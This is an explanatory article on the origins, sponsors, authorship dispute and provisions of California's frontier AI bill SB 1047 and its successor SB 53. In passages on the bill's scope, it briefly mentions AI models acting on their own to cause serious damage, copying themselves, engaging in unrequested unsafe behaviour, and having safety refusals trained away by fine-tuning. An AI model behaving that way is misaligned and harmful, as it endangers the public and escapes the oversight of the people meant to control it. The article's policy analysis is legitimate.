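# How California's SB 1047 frontier AI bill was conceived, drafted, sponsored and passed by the Senate

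## Background and the 2023 outline bill, SB 294

California Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for catastrophic dangers and guard against them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), that law imposes disclosure, reporting and transparency duties on developers of large "frontier" models, meaning models at or beyond the most capable level of their time. SB 1047 grew out of SB 294, a short outline of an AI safety law that Wiener published in September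 2023.

### How a bill moves through the California Legislature

In Congress, a bill's "sponsor" is the legislator whose name is on it. In California that legislator is the "author", and a sponsor is usually an outside group or individual who brings the idea or wording to a legislator and then works for the bill's passage, as the lobbyist Chris Micheli explained in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (2024). SB 1047 had one author, Wiener. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, lists its three sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Some bill trackers follow the congressional usage and list Wiener as a sponsor.

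The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* covers most of the steps in passing a bill. After the author introduces a bill in one house, it receives a number, and that house's Rules Committee sends it to one or more policy committees. Before each hearing, legislative staff write an analysis of how the bill would change the law, often with a list of supporters and opponents. A bill that would cost the state money must also get through the Appropriations Committee, which can hold expensive bills on its "suspense file" and decide on them together later. The whole house then votes, with 40 members in the Senate and 80 in the Assembly. The second house repeats the process. If it amends the bill, the first house must approve the changes before the governor can sign or veto it.

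SB 294 was an "intent bill", which states what the Legislature means to do but changes nothing if passed. In *Designating 'Spot' Bills in the California Legislature*, Micheli (2026) distinguishes intent bills from "spot bills", which are placeholders that make a trivial edit to existing law. Senator Scott Wiener's staff explained in a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, that lawmakers sometimes print an outline to draw comment, then amend in the full text and start the formal process. They cited a single-payer healthcare bill in the Assembly that was taking the same path.

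### How Wiener came to the subject

Wiener said in an October 2025 podcast interview that the first version of the bill came out of conversations about AI safety (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, *Scaling Laws*, 2025). By his account, people he trusted, including AI lab employees and startup founders, asked him to talk with them about the subject, and he went to a series of dinners and salons. The guests were excited about the technology, but they worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs, and they wanted to explore a policy approach.

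Cade Metz and Cecilia Kang had given a similar account in August 2024, in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. They wrote that the bill had roots in "AI salons" that Wiener attended in San Francisco in 2023 with "young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers". Wiener remembered lab staff and founders being there. The two descriptions can both be true, but they give different impressions of whose worries had reached him.

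Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, tells a more personal version. He says somebody asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to the senator's office. A few months later she heard that the senator had taken her words to heart and was thinking hard about how he could help. The anecdote is secondhand and was written after the veto, and Alexander concedes, citing the Times report, that the idea can't have been entirely her doing. It agrees with Wiener's own account on one point, that people already worried about AI risk approached him and he listened.

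### What SB 294 contained

Wiener unveiled the outline on 13 September 2023. It ran to less than three pages, and its full wording survives as struck-out text in a later version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 294* (2024). It opened with findings that AI models could pass the bar exam and write working code, and might widen access to medicine and education. According to the findings, the models might also help with automated cybercrime, mass propaganda or the design of biological weapons, and even leading experts could not fully explain how they worked or predict what the next ones would do. Because AI progress could be self-reinforcing, the bill said, the Legislature should act before the harm arrived. The last finding was that safeguards should not concentrate power in a few corporations or stifle innovation.

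The statements of intent followed the findings, and disclosure took up the most space in them. The duties would apply only to models trained with more than some set amount of computation, so that they would cover only the leading edge of the industry. Computation was a natural threshold to use in 2023. Wiener's office cited estimates that the computing power behind the largest systems had doubled about every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade, and training costs had risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

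A company above the line might have to give the state:

- a plan for "responsible scaling", covering what it would do as it trained models with more computation than any existing one;
- an analysis of the risks to public safety, both from malicious users and from unintended consequences;
- its current safeguards, and an assessment of whether some level of AI capability would outrun them;
- the tests it ran to get early warning of such capabilities, and how often it ran them;
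- a roadmap for improving the safeguards if the risks grew.

The state could ask for this evidence before development began, at checkpoints during very large training runs, and at regular intervals throughout.

The list was meant to make a company commit in advance to what it would do if test results gave a warning, decide which results would count as one, and tell the state. The company would make the first judgment about safety. A reviewing body would read the submissions and could carry out further audits of laboratories whose analysis was "not satisfactory". The press release from Wiener's office described this power slightly more broadly, as additional audits "as needed". The outline had no licence requirement, and auditing was the only power it specified for the reviewing body.

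The liability clause was shorter but potentially more consequential. Wiener proposed to hold liable those who failed to take appropriate precautions against malicious use or unintended consequences. Liability could fall jointly on the wrongdoer and on any party that had foreseeably made a powerful system available without proper safeguards. If a criminal used a model in a cyberattack that its developer should have foreseen, the victims might have a claim against both. The clause also mentioned data retention rules, so that investigators could reconstruct the model's role.

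The outline would also require developers to secure frontier models against "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced hackers, including foreign governments, who stay inside a network for long periods. Cloud companies would have to run "Know Your Customer" checks, like those at banks, on anyone renting enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The state would set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers. Wiener also included a promise to keep AI from worsening inequality and job losses, but gave no mechanism for doing so, and his office left the promise out of the press release.

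All of this was tentative, since the disclosure framework "may include, but is not limited to" the items above. The press release described a framework that "establishes strong liability", so its readers could easily have missed how little the bill's text would have established.

### What Wiener left open

Wiener acknowledged gaps in the outline in an interview with TIME the day before its unveiling. The largest was the lack of a computing threshold, without which nobody could tell which companies the law would cover. The law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that Wiener had not defined "frontier" models either. The outline allowed either the Legislature to set the threshold or a public agency to set it through guidance. Wiener told TIME he wanted to leave it to lawmakers.

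Wiener had not settled who would be liable. When TIME asked about corporations and individual staff, he answered, "That is to be discussed and decided." He said he didn't want to prejudge it, as long as companies and labs had a real incentive to take the matter seriously. The outline also left the meaning of "appropriate precautions" to the eventual legislation or to agency guidance.

Then there was enforcement. Wiener said he did not think any state agency could implement the law "tomorrow", and that California lacked the capacity to audit AI systems. He was undecided between widening an existing agency's mandate and creating a new one, and told TIME that the choice would ultimately be Newsom's. (Two years later, on *Scaling Laws*, he called picking the agency one of the most annoying parts of legislating, because of the fighting it sets off.)

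The outline set no threshold and did not say who could be sued or who would enforce it, which made it hard to oppose and hard to give useful comments on. Wiener said he planned to collect reactions in the autumn of 2023 and have the full text ready in January. The law could take effect at the start of 2025 at the earliest.

### Who advised, and who answered

Wiener's office said that he had consulted "a broad array of experts in industry and academia" and named one organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems safe. Its founder, Paul Christiano, argued in the press release that most of the risk would go away, and nearly all of the benefit remain, if labs had clear policies for spotting early signs of dangerous capabilities and responding to them. The disclosure clause of SB 294, which covers early-warning tests and planned responses,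 closely resembles this proposal. The resemblance suggests that ARC's thinking shaped the clause, but it is not proof that anyone at ARC drafted any of it.

The office also quoted Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, who thought that regulating advanced AI after the harm had happened was "unacceptably dangerous". It also quoted a tweet by Roy Bahat, head of the venture firm Bloomberg Beta, who welcomed California's interest and hoped for more public money for research "along with appropriate limits on AI". Christiano and Grace worked on AI risk professionally, so their support was to be expected. The release does not mention any of the three organisations that later sponsored SB 1047.

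Wiener says he received few of the reactions he had asked for. On *Scaling Laws* he recalled texting a link to the outline to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it. "You could hear a pin drop," he said. He also said that he later sent a draft of SB 1047 to people who ended up opposing it, and that some of them called it reasonable. He was responding to a question about accusations of secretive drafting, so he had good reason to stress his openness, and he declined to name the recipients. The core of his claim is still easy to confirm, since the outline was published and both TIME and the San Francisco Chronicle covered it. But the outline was only three pages long and left much of the eventual bill blank, so silence about it may not count as a missed chance to object.

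### What became of SB 294

Wiener introduced SB 294 on 2 February 2023 as a housing bill about how much floor area cities must allow in apartment projects. On 13 September, shortly before the legislative year ended, the Senate suspended its rules and Wiener replaced the bill's entire contents with the AI outline. The Senate's glossary calls such a replacement a "hijack", whether or not the bill's author agrees to it.

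The next day the Senate withdrew the bill from the Governance and Finance Committee and sent it to the Rules Committee, according to the history in LegiScan's *CA SB294*. Government Technology's *AI Bill Could Create State Agency to Regulate the Tech*, a reprint of the Chronicle's report, misreports this in an editor's note, which has the bill reaching the Rules Committee "before being withdrawn". The withdrawal came first and only moved the bill between committees. The AI outline then stayed in the Rules Committee until the new year.

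On 3 January 2024 Wiener replaced the contents of SB 294 again, this time with a health bill. It would have required insurers that refused mental health treatment to patients up to the age of 26 to send the case automatically to independent review. He had tried the same idea in 2023 in another bill, which CalMatters' *SB 238* lists as stopping in committee on 1 September. The new SB 294 passed the Senate on 29 January by 31 votes to 7, went to the Assembly, and reached the Appropriations suspense file in July. The committee held it there on 15 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 294*, ending the bill's progress.

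The AI proposal needed a new number because Wiener had used SB 294 for a health bill. LegiScan's history doesn't give his reasons, but judging from the dates, a likely one was the January deadline. The California constitution bars a house from acting further on a bill from the first year of a session if it has not passed that bill by 31 January of the second. An AI bill that stayed in SB 294 would have needed its full text, committee hearings and a floor vote within four weeks of the Legislature's return. The health bill met the deadline with two days to spare, but lawmakers already knew its subject. A bill introduced in February 2024 did not face that deadline. Wiener may have had other reasons, such as wanting a quick second try for the health bill.

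### The veto and SB 53

SB 1047 got further than SB 294, its outline bill. It passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9 before it reached Governor Newsom, who vetoed it. In his veto letter, which Alexander quotes, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Alexander thought this argument was a pretext and doubted that anyone sincerely believed it. Newsom also convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models.

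Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the expert group had finished its work. "We can't wait until the summer to introduce a bill," he told KQED. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) consisted of a single sentence, which declared an intent to enact safeguards for frontier models and to build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the group's findings. Wiener had also started with an outline bill in 2023, but this one was shorter and better timed. Because he introduced it in the first January of a two-year session, there was a whole year to expand it into a full law under its original number.

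Wiener says he started SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and whistleblower protection, and added the rest after the expert group reported. The final version applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they respond. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". On *Scaling Laws*, Wiener described SB 53 as a transparency law and SB 1047 as a liability law.

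In that respect SB 53 is closer to the first item in the 2023 outline than to SB 1047. Both SB 53 and that item rely on companies disclosing their tests, warning thresholds and planned responses. SB 53 drops the customer checks for cloud companies and the liability for failing to take precautions, leaving only civil penalties of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules. In the summer of 2025 the bill still required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in the last round of amendments to meet opponents' objections.

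## The three sponsors and the dispute over who wrote the bill

None of SB 1047's three sponsors had a public role in the September 2023 outline, but all three had signed on by 8 February 2024. Wiener's office named them in its press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, and one of them, Economic Security California Action, issued its own announcement that day.

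Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that Wiener put out the outline first and then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation. Wiener contacted all three groups as part of that search, Calvin said in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast. Calvin gave no dates, so it is hard to say which group came first or how much of those five months each had to work on the text.

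### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, after finishing a computer science PhD at Berkeley, according to Time. The Center does technical research, tries to bring more people into the field and briefs policymakers. It is best known for releasing a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

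A year later, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the statement in reply to Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 1047. The group had complained that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about machines run amok, and the staff cited the statement as proof that leading figures in industry and academia took the threat seriously. That was a fair answer to a claim that the fears had no basis at all. But the statement contains no argument, and signing it committed nobody to any particular law. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, and his company came out against SB 1047 in August 2024, as Calvin recounted in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

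The Action Fund is a separate organisation that lobbies, which US tax law allows charities like the Center to do only within limits. In May 2024, Calvin said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* that the Center had set up the Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept getting in touch. It is less clear how closely the Fund's creation was tied to SB 1047. Calvin told Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication that ran several pieces critical of the bill, that the Fund was created after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The editors then printed a slightly different order of events, in which Wiener contacted the Center, the Center created the Fund, and Wiener asked the Fund to sponsor the bill only after that.

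Critics of the bill scrutinized the Center's funding. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to the effective altruism (EA) movement, had given the Center about $10 million, according to Pirate Wires. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them consider reducing AI risk a high priority.) *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that when someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with links to the movement, Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things". The funding shows that the Center shared its funder's concerns, but not that the funder was involved in the bill.

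In its letter to the Judiciary Committee, the Center began with the benefits of AI in healthcare and scientific research, then quoted its own 2023 statement. It also pointed to events of the previous week, including a call by American and Chinese scientists for "red lines" in AI development and new demonstrations of AI agents that could write code and take hundreds of actions unsupervised. Finally, the Center quoted METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested early versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models. METR said developers now needed to check carefully whether any model more capable than GPT-4 could copy itself or cause a catastrophe, because it was "no longer obvious" that such a model couldn't.

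People who think extinction is very unlikely can still accept this argument for testing under uncertainty. Calvin made the same case to a general audience, telling KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, since hackers or foreign states might use AI to take down critical infrastructure.

### Encode Justice

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, and served as its president. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in late 2024 that a group of teenagers had started it and that in four years it had grown to a thousand young people across every inhabited continent. That would put the founding around 2020.

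Revanur said in Wiener's February release that it was "incredible to see youth input embedded in this landmark bill", but she did not say which parts came from young people. The passage from Encode's letter that the committee staff reproduced does not focus on young people. It briefly lists what developers would have to do before and after release, and most of its argument is about how few companies the bill would affect. Encode told the committee that models above the threshold would cost at least $100 million to develop and did not yet publicly exist, that leading companies already followed the practices in question, and that smaller startups and academics would face no burden.

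Wiener used nearly the same points in his own reply to critics, so either the coalition had agreed on its message or one had borrowed from the other. The message did not work as well as they hoped. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Goldman in July that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive against what he considered "super-reasonable issues".

### Economic Security California Action and the market rules

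The third sponsor, Economic Security, came from a different part of politics. Alexander describes it as a progressive nonprofit that wants the benefits of AI shared broadly, and jokes that, unlike the other two sponsors, it "isn't part of our conspiracy". Teri Olle was its California director. The group's announcement of 8 February, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), presented SB 1047 as a bill to create CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and its headline did not mention AI safety regulation.

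Economic Security argued in its letter to the committee that AI was one of America's most concentrated markets, despite weekly news of investments and spin-offs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to two of the most expensive things an AI company needs, cloud computing and large models. They also owned businesses upstream and downstream, so they could give some competitors better prices than others. A startup with no ties to them might have to buy its computing power from a company that had a stake in its rival.

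SB 1047 addressed this in two ways. One was CalCompute, which would give researchers, startups and community groups another source of computing power. The California Department of Technology would hire consultants to plan a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, with staff to run it and help people use it. The consultants would also have to propose how to choose which projects got access. Both provisions were meant to narrow a very large gap in computing resources. Committee staff cited a Washington Post report that Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

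The pricing rules would have required any developer selling access to a covered model (one above the bill's size threshold), and any company operating a large enough computing cluster, to publish a uniform price schedule. They would also have forbidden unlawful discrimination and "noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or granting access. Cluster operators could still have offered free or discounted computing to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial researchers. The rules would have made it harder to give a favoured company a private deal, but they seem to have left room for bulk discounts, because the published price was for a given quality and quantity. A big lab might therefore still have paid less per unit than a small one.

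CalCompute was popular, and even Chamber of Progress commended it while opposing the rest of the bill. The main worry about it came from a supporter, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The bill let the state accept private donations for the cluster, and the Institute warned that these would probably come from the large companies the bill was supposed to regulate. It asked Wiener to limit donors' influence and use public money where possible. The pricing rules were gone from the bill by August 2024, according to Calvin on The Cognitive Revolution.

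### Where CalCompute came from

Alexander writes that Economic Security "came up with the idea of CalCompute". He reports, as hearsay, that somebody then made a deal, and the group's wish list and the AI safety community's ended up in a single bill. Most of his post comes from anonymous sources on the pro-SB 1047 side.

The dates don't fit this version. CalCompute was already in SB 294 in September 2023, under the same name and alongside the safety rules. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in its release that CalCompute built on a Stanford proposal for a National Research Cloud, and did not mention Economic Security. Calvin says Wiener approached the sponsors only after the SB 294 outline was out. Economic Security could have suggested the idea to Wiener informally before September, but there is no sign of this in the group's February announcement or in Olle's comments, which praise CalCompute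 without saying the group came up with it.

If Economic Security added anything of its own to the bill, it was most likely the pricing rules. SB 294 had nothing on pricing, and the rules appeared in the first text published after the group joined. When committee staff explained why the rules were needed, they quoted Economic Security at length. This evidence is circumstantial, since Wiener also defended the rules and could have got them from someone else.

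### Who wrote the text

Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center think tank and one of the bill's most persistent critics, wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety and Hendrycks had drafted the bill "in all but name". He called Hendrycks its "intellectual driving force". Brandon Gorrell had used the same phrase about the Action Fund in Pirate Wires in July. Ball, also writing in Pirate Wires, referred readers to Gorrell's reporting for the details, so the two articles should not count as independent confirmation.

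Their evidence is mostly about influence. Gorrell noted that Hendrycks posted a detailed defence of the provisions shortly after the bill's introduction and testified for it on 2 July. Ball added that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, Wiener's best-known cause, and that $500,000 of that had gone to California YIMBY by the time it sponsored one of his housing bills. These facts make it plausible that Wiener would listen to effective altruists and that Hendrycks knew the bill well, but they don't show who wrote any clause of it.

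Calvin's statements are more useful because he took part. He said on a podcast in May 2024 that the sponsors had given technical advice, but that Wiener and his legislative director were very involved and had the final say on what went in. He also seems to have said that the sponsors proposed changes to the wording, but the automatic transcript is garbled at that point. Gorrell's cleaned-up quotation leaves the remark out, although it would have helped Gorrell's case. In August Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the three groups had worked on putting "technical meat on the bones" of the outline. He said that some legislators leave a lot to their staff and allies, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details" and wanted to be sure he understood and agreed with the approach.

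Calvin's admission that the sponsors supplied much of the detail is more informative than his praise for Wiener, because a lobbyist has good reason to flatter the senator he works with and to play down his own part.

Wiener emphasised how many people he had consulted. In an August 2024 interview with Lawfare, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, he said that he had started work a year and a half earlier and had kept "an open door" ever since. That would put the start in early 2023, well before the sponsors joined, according to Calvin's account. But when asked in the same interview how a developer of open models could satisfy the bill's standard, he answered that he was "not a technologist" and that the question was one for an expert in testing. He is unlikely to have written the technical definitions without a lot of help.

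The texts support the same conclusion. SB 294 already had most of the bill's main parts but lacked the numbers, definitions and enforcer that were added between September and February. The sponsors very probably supplied many of these additions, as sponsors in California often do.

One fact Ball reports also counts against the idea that the Center simply wrote the law it wanted. In early 2024, the Center proposed stringent regulation of models trained with more than 10^23 operations. SB 1047's threshold was 10^26, a thousand times higher and the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many people in the AI safety community wanted stronger measures, such as licensing or strict liability (under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful), and that the bill had none of them. The text was a compromise with what could pass, perhaps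 because the Center held back for tactical reasons or because Wiener insisted.

The phrase "in all but name" is therefore too strong for the bill's design, most of which Wiener had published before the Action Fund became a sponsor. It could be close to the truth for the detailed wording, but nobody has produced a draft, an email or a first-hand statement that settles the question. The case that Hendrycks personally wrote the bill is weaker still. He ran the parent organisation, promoted the bill and probably had some say in its technical content, but Calvin is the one who described doing the work.

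### Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

In July 2024 the dispute over who wrote the bill turned to whether Hendrycks could profit from it. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes AI safety and security tools, which launched publicly on 16 July. Three days later Gorrell published his article. SB 1047 by then required outside audits of large models, and Gorrell argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market his own organisation had helped to create. Gorrell also thought Gray Swan might gain power over the whole industry if its tools became the standard way to show that a model was safe.

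Hendrycks had replied to such suggestions on X before the article came out. He said the bill called for the kind of audit an accounting firm does, which would check whether a company had done what it said it would, not whether its testing was any good. He added that Gray Swan had no plans to offer these audits and that, as an adviser, he was not involved in any such work. Gorrell was unconvinced, pointing out that Gray Swan's website called Hendrycks a co-founder as well as an adviser, and that an accounting firm would still need test data from somewhere. One of Gray Swan's first products, Shade, could provide that data.

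The charge is strongest on that last point, because a law that makes companies test their models will increase demand for testing tools, whoever does the audits. But the audit provisions don't fit well with the claim that Hendrycks's group wrote the bill to create business for him. The version before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April required developers to use outside auditors only "as appropriate", and would have let the state accredit firms to certify compliance. The Future of Life Institute urged Wiener to go further, with state audits or mandatory independent ones, and committee staff suggested something similar. According to Calvin, rules for auditors were added later, through the Assembly's privacy committee.

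On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. Fortune (2024) later reported both the criticism and the divestment. Ball still thought the episode showed how easily such conflicts arise when one person works on research, legislation and startups at once. He had a point, because Hendrycks divested only after the press had noticed. But after that, Hendrycks no longer stood to gain from Gray Swan's sales if the bill passed.

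Alexander later wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity because of the accusations. He then added a correction saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and that the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. Hendrycks advises xAI on safety for a symbolic salary of $1 and holds no equity in it, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography.

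### The sponsors of SB 53

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53 in 2025. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, announced in July that it was sponsoring the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, which had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the same three sponsors but uses Encode's old name. Secure AI Project co-founder Thomas Woodside praised the bill for giving the public "visibility" into how developers keep their systems secure.

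Encode's announcement does not explain why the Action Fund was missing. The people changed less than the organisations did. Calvin, the lawyer who had spoken for the Center on SB 1047, was now working on its successor for Encode, another sponsor, as general counsel and vice president of state affairs.

SB 53 kept half of Economic Security's part of the agenda, including CalCompute but not the pricing rules. In *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), the group's parent organisation, Economic Security Project, listed CalCompute ahead of the transparency rules and said that the law "creates" it. For CalCompute, the bill's July text provided only for a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster and report by the start of 2027, and even that depended on the Legislature setting aside the money.

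## The bill introduced in February 2024 and the reasons given for it

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 and announced it the next day. The introduced text was nearly twenty pages long and filled in most of what he had left blank in the September outline.

### Which models the bill covered

The bill's duties applied to developers of "covered models". A model was covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers). It was also covered if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as such a model on the benchmarks, or standard tests, that the industry uses for leading systems. A further clause covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general ability.

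Senator Scott Wiener's office said that training at this scale would cost over $100 million and produce something "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today". The $100 million reflected costs in early 2024. The definition of a covered model contained no dollar figure, so a model could still be covered if cheaper chips cut its training cost to a tenth of that amount.

The bill was concerned with "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to cause one of these harms, and that the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model:

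- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be crimes if a human did them;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The comparison was with a world without covered models, so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's covered model was just as helpful to terrorists, although it could point to textbooks or smaller models. A capability also counted if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring it out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests was therefore not enough if an expert could easily train the refusals away.

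### A developer's duties, step by step

Suppose a company plans to spend $150 million, not counting labour, to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is twice the computing threshold, so the bill covers the model however well it performs.

Before training starts, the company must decide whether it can make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it must be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model will have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. It may do so if it expects the model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already has such a determination, or than a smaller model that clearly lacks hazardous capabilities. It would then certify its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury, and most of the other duties would no longer apply. But this company wants to build the strongest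 model on the market and has nothing stronger to compare it with, so in this example it does not certify.

The company may still train the model if it first puts safeguards in place. It must protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft by sophisticated hackers, and it must be able to shut the model down promptly. It must also write a safety and security protocol that specifies which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and when the company would order a shutdown. The company must put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, give the state a copy, review it every year and submit any changes within ten business days. It may not begin training if there is still an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause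 one of the listed harms.

The shutdown duty was badly worded. It covered every copy and modified version of a model on machines in the custody or control "of a person", and Wiener's text did not specify which person. The duty was manageable if that meant the developer, but if it meant anyone, no company that had published its weights for download could have complied.

Our company may rent its computers from the operator of a "computing cluster", which the bill defined as a set of linked machines able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, this training run would take at least 23 days. The operator would have to record who the customer was, its business purpose, how it paid and which internet addresses it used, then check the information every year and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have to assess whether the customer meant to "deploy" a covered model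 on the cluster. Wiener probably meant training as well, since the duty began when a customer used enough computing power to train one.

Once training ends, the company tests the model. If the results support a positive safety determination, the company sends its methods and results to the state within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after release. If they don't, perhaps because the model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent, the company can still release it. Before doing so, it must put in place reasonable safeguards against the listed harms, set reasonable conditions for anyone who builds on the model, and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace harmful actions to the model and its user. It must hold the model back only if an unreasonable risk remains. The company makes that judgment itself, because the bill requires no licence and creates no state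 office to approve releases.

A company that releases a model on these terms must certify its compliance every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior signs the certificate, which describes the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the protocol will not be enough. The company must also tell the state within 72 hours of learning, or having good reason to believe, that thieves have copied the weights, that important controls have failed, or that the model has engaged in a sustained run of unsafe behaviour that no user asked for. These incident reports are also required for models with a positive safety determination.

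A careless determination would not protect the company either. The bill treated a determination as unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk, and a risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or the federal AI Safety Institute, had identified it by the time of release. The bill did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so, read literally, it could put a company at fault for missing a risk that a competitor had found and kept to itself.

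### The new state office and the penalties

The certificates and reports would go to a new Frontier Model Division inside the California Department of Technology, funded partly by fees on developers. The Division would publish summaries of the certificates and anonymised incident reports, advise the Attorney General about possible violations, and accredit outside firms to check compliance. An advisory committee would tell the Governor when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency. The Division could not veto a model, but developers without a positive safety determination had to "implement all covered guidance", including the Division's.

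The Division would also propose jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. Jurors would consider how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and whether the developer had followed it. Wiener said in February that victims might already be able to sue under the common law, and that he did not want to replace those remedies. The instructions would have let the documents the bill required influence such cases.

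Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill. A court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one. For the $150 million model, the maximums are $15 million and $45 million. Both are much less than the $500 million in damage the bill was supposed to prevent, but a court could also award damages to people who had suffered harm. It could order the model fully shut down or even deleted. Wiener's bill also required courts to disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid liability.

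His office described these powers more narrowly than his bill did. According to the release, the Attorney General could hold a developer accountable if its model caused severe harm or its negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety. In the bill, that condition applied to injunctions and deletion orders, but not to fines. Our company could have faced a $15 million penalty for filing its incident report a week late, though a court could have set a far smaller one.

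The state would have had trouble discovering violations from outside, so the bill relied partly on employees. Developers could not prevent staff from reporting suspected violations to the Attorney General or punish them for doing so, and had to tell everyone working on covered models about these rights. The Attorney General could make complaints public. The rest of the bill covered CalCompute and the pricing rules.

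### Why Wiener wanted a state law

Wiener first argued for acting early, as he had in his 2023 outline. In the release he said that AI offered an opportunity to apply "hard lessons learned over the last decade" about letting a new technology grow unchecked. He didn't name the technology, but social media is the obvious candidate. Legislators had years of experience with social media's effects by the time they turned to it, while nobody had yet seen the harms listed in SB 1047. The lesson therefore supports acting early but gives little help in deciding what the rules should be.

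The companies had already made voluntary commitments on security and testing. Wiener's office praised them for this, but he did not think it was enough. He told Semafor's technology editor in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* (Albergotti, 2024) that some labs took safety more seriously than others, and that there had been concern about inadequate safety protocols at one large corporation, which he declined to name. "You can't just trust people to do what you want them to do," he said. He thought a common standard would also help the labs, because they would know what the state expected of them. The anecdote about the unnamed corporation can't be checked, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever a competitor gets ahead.

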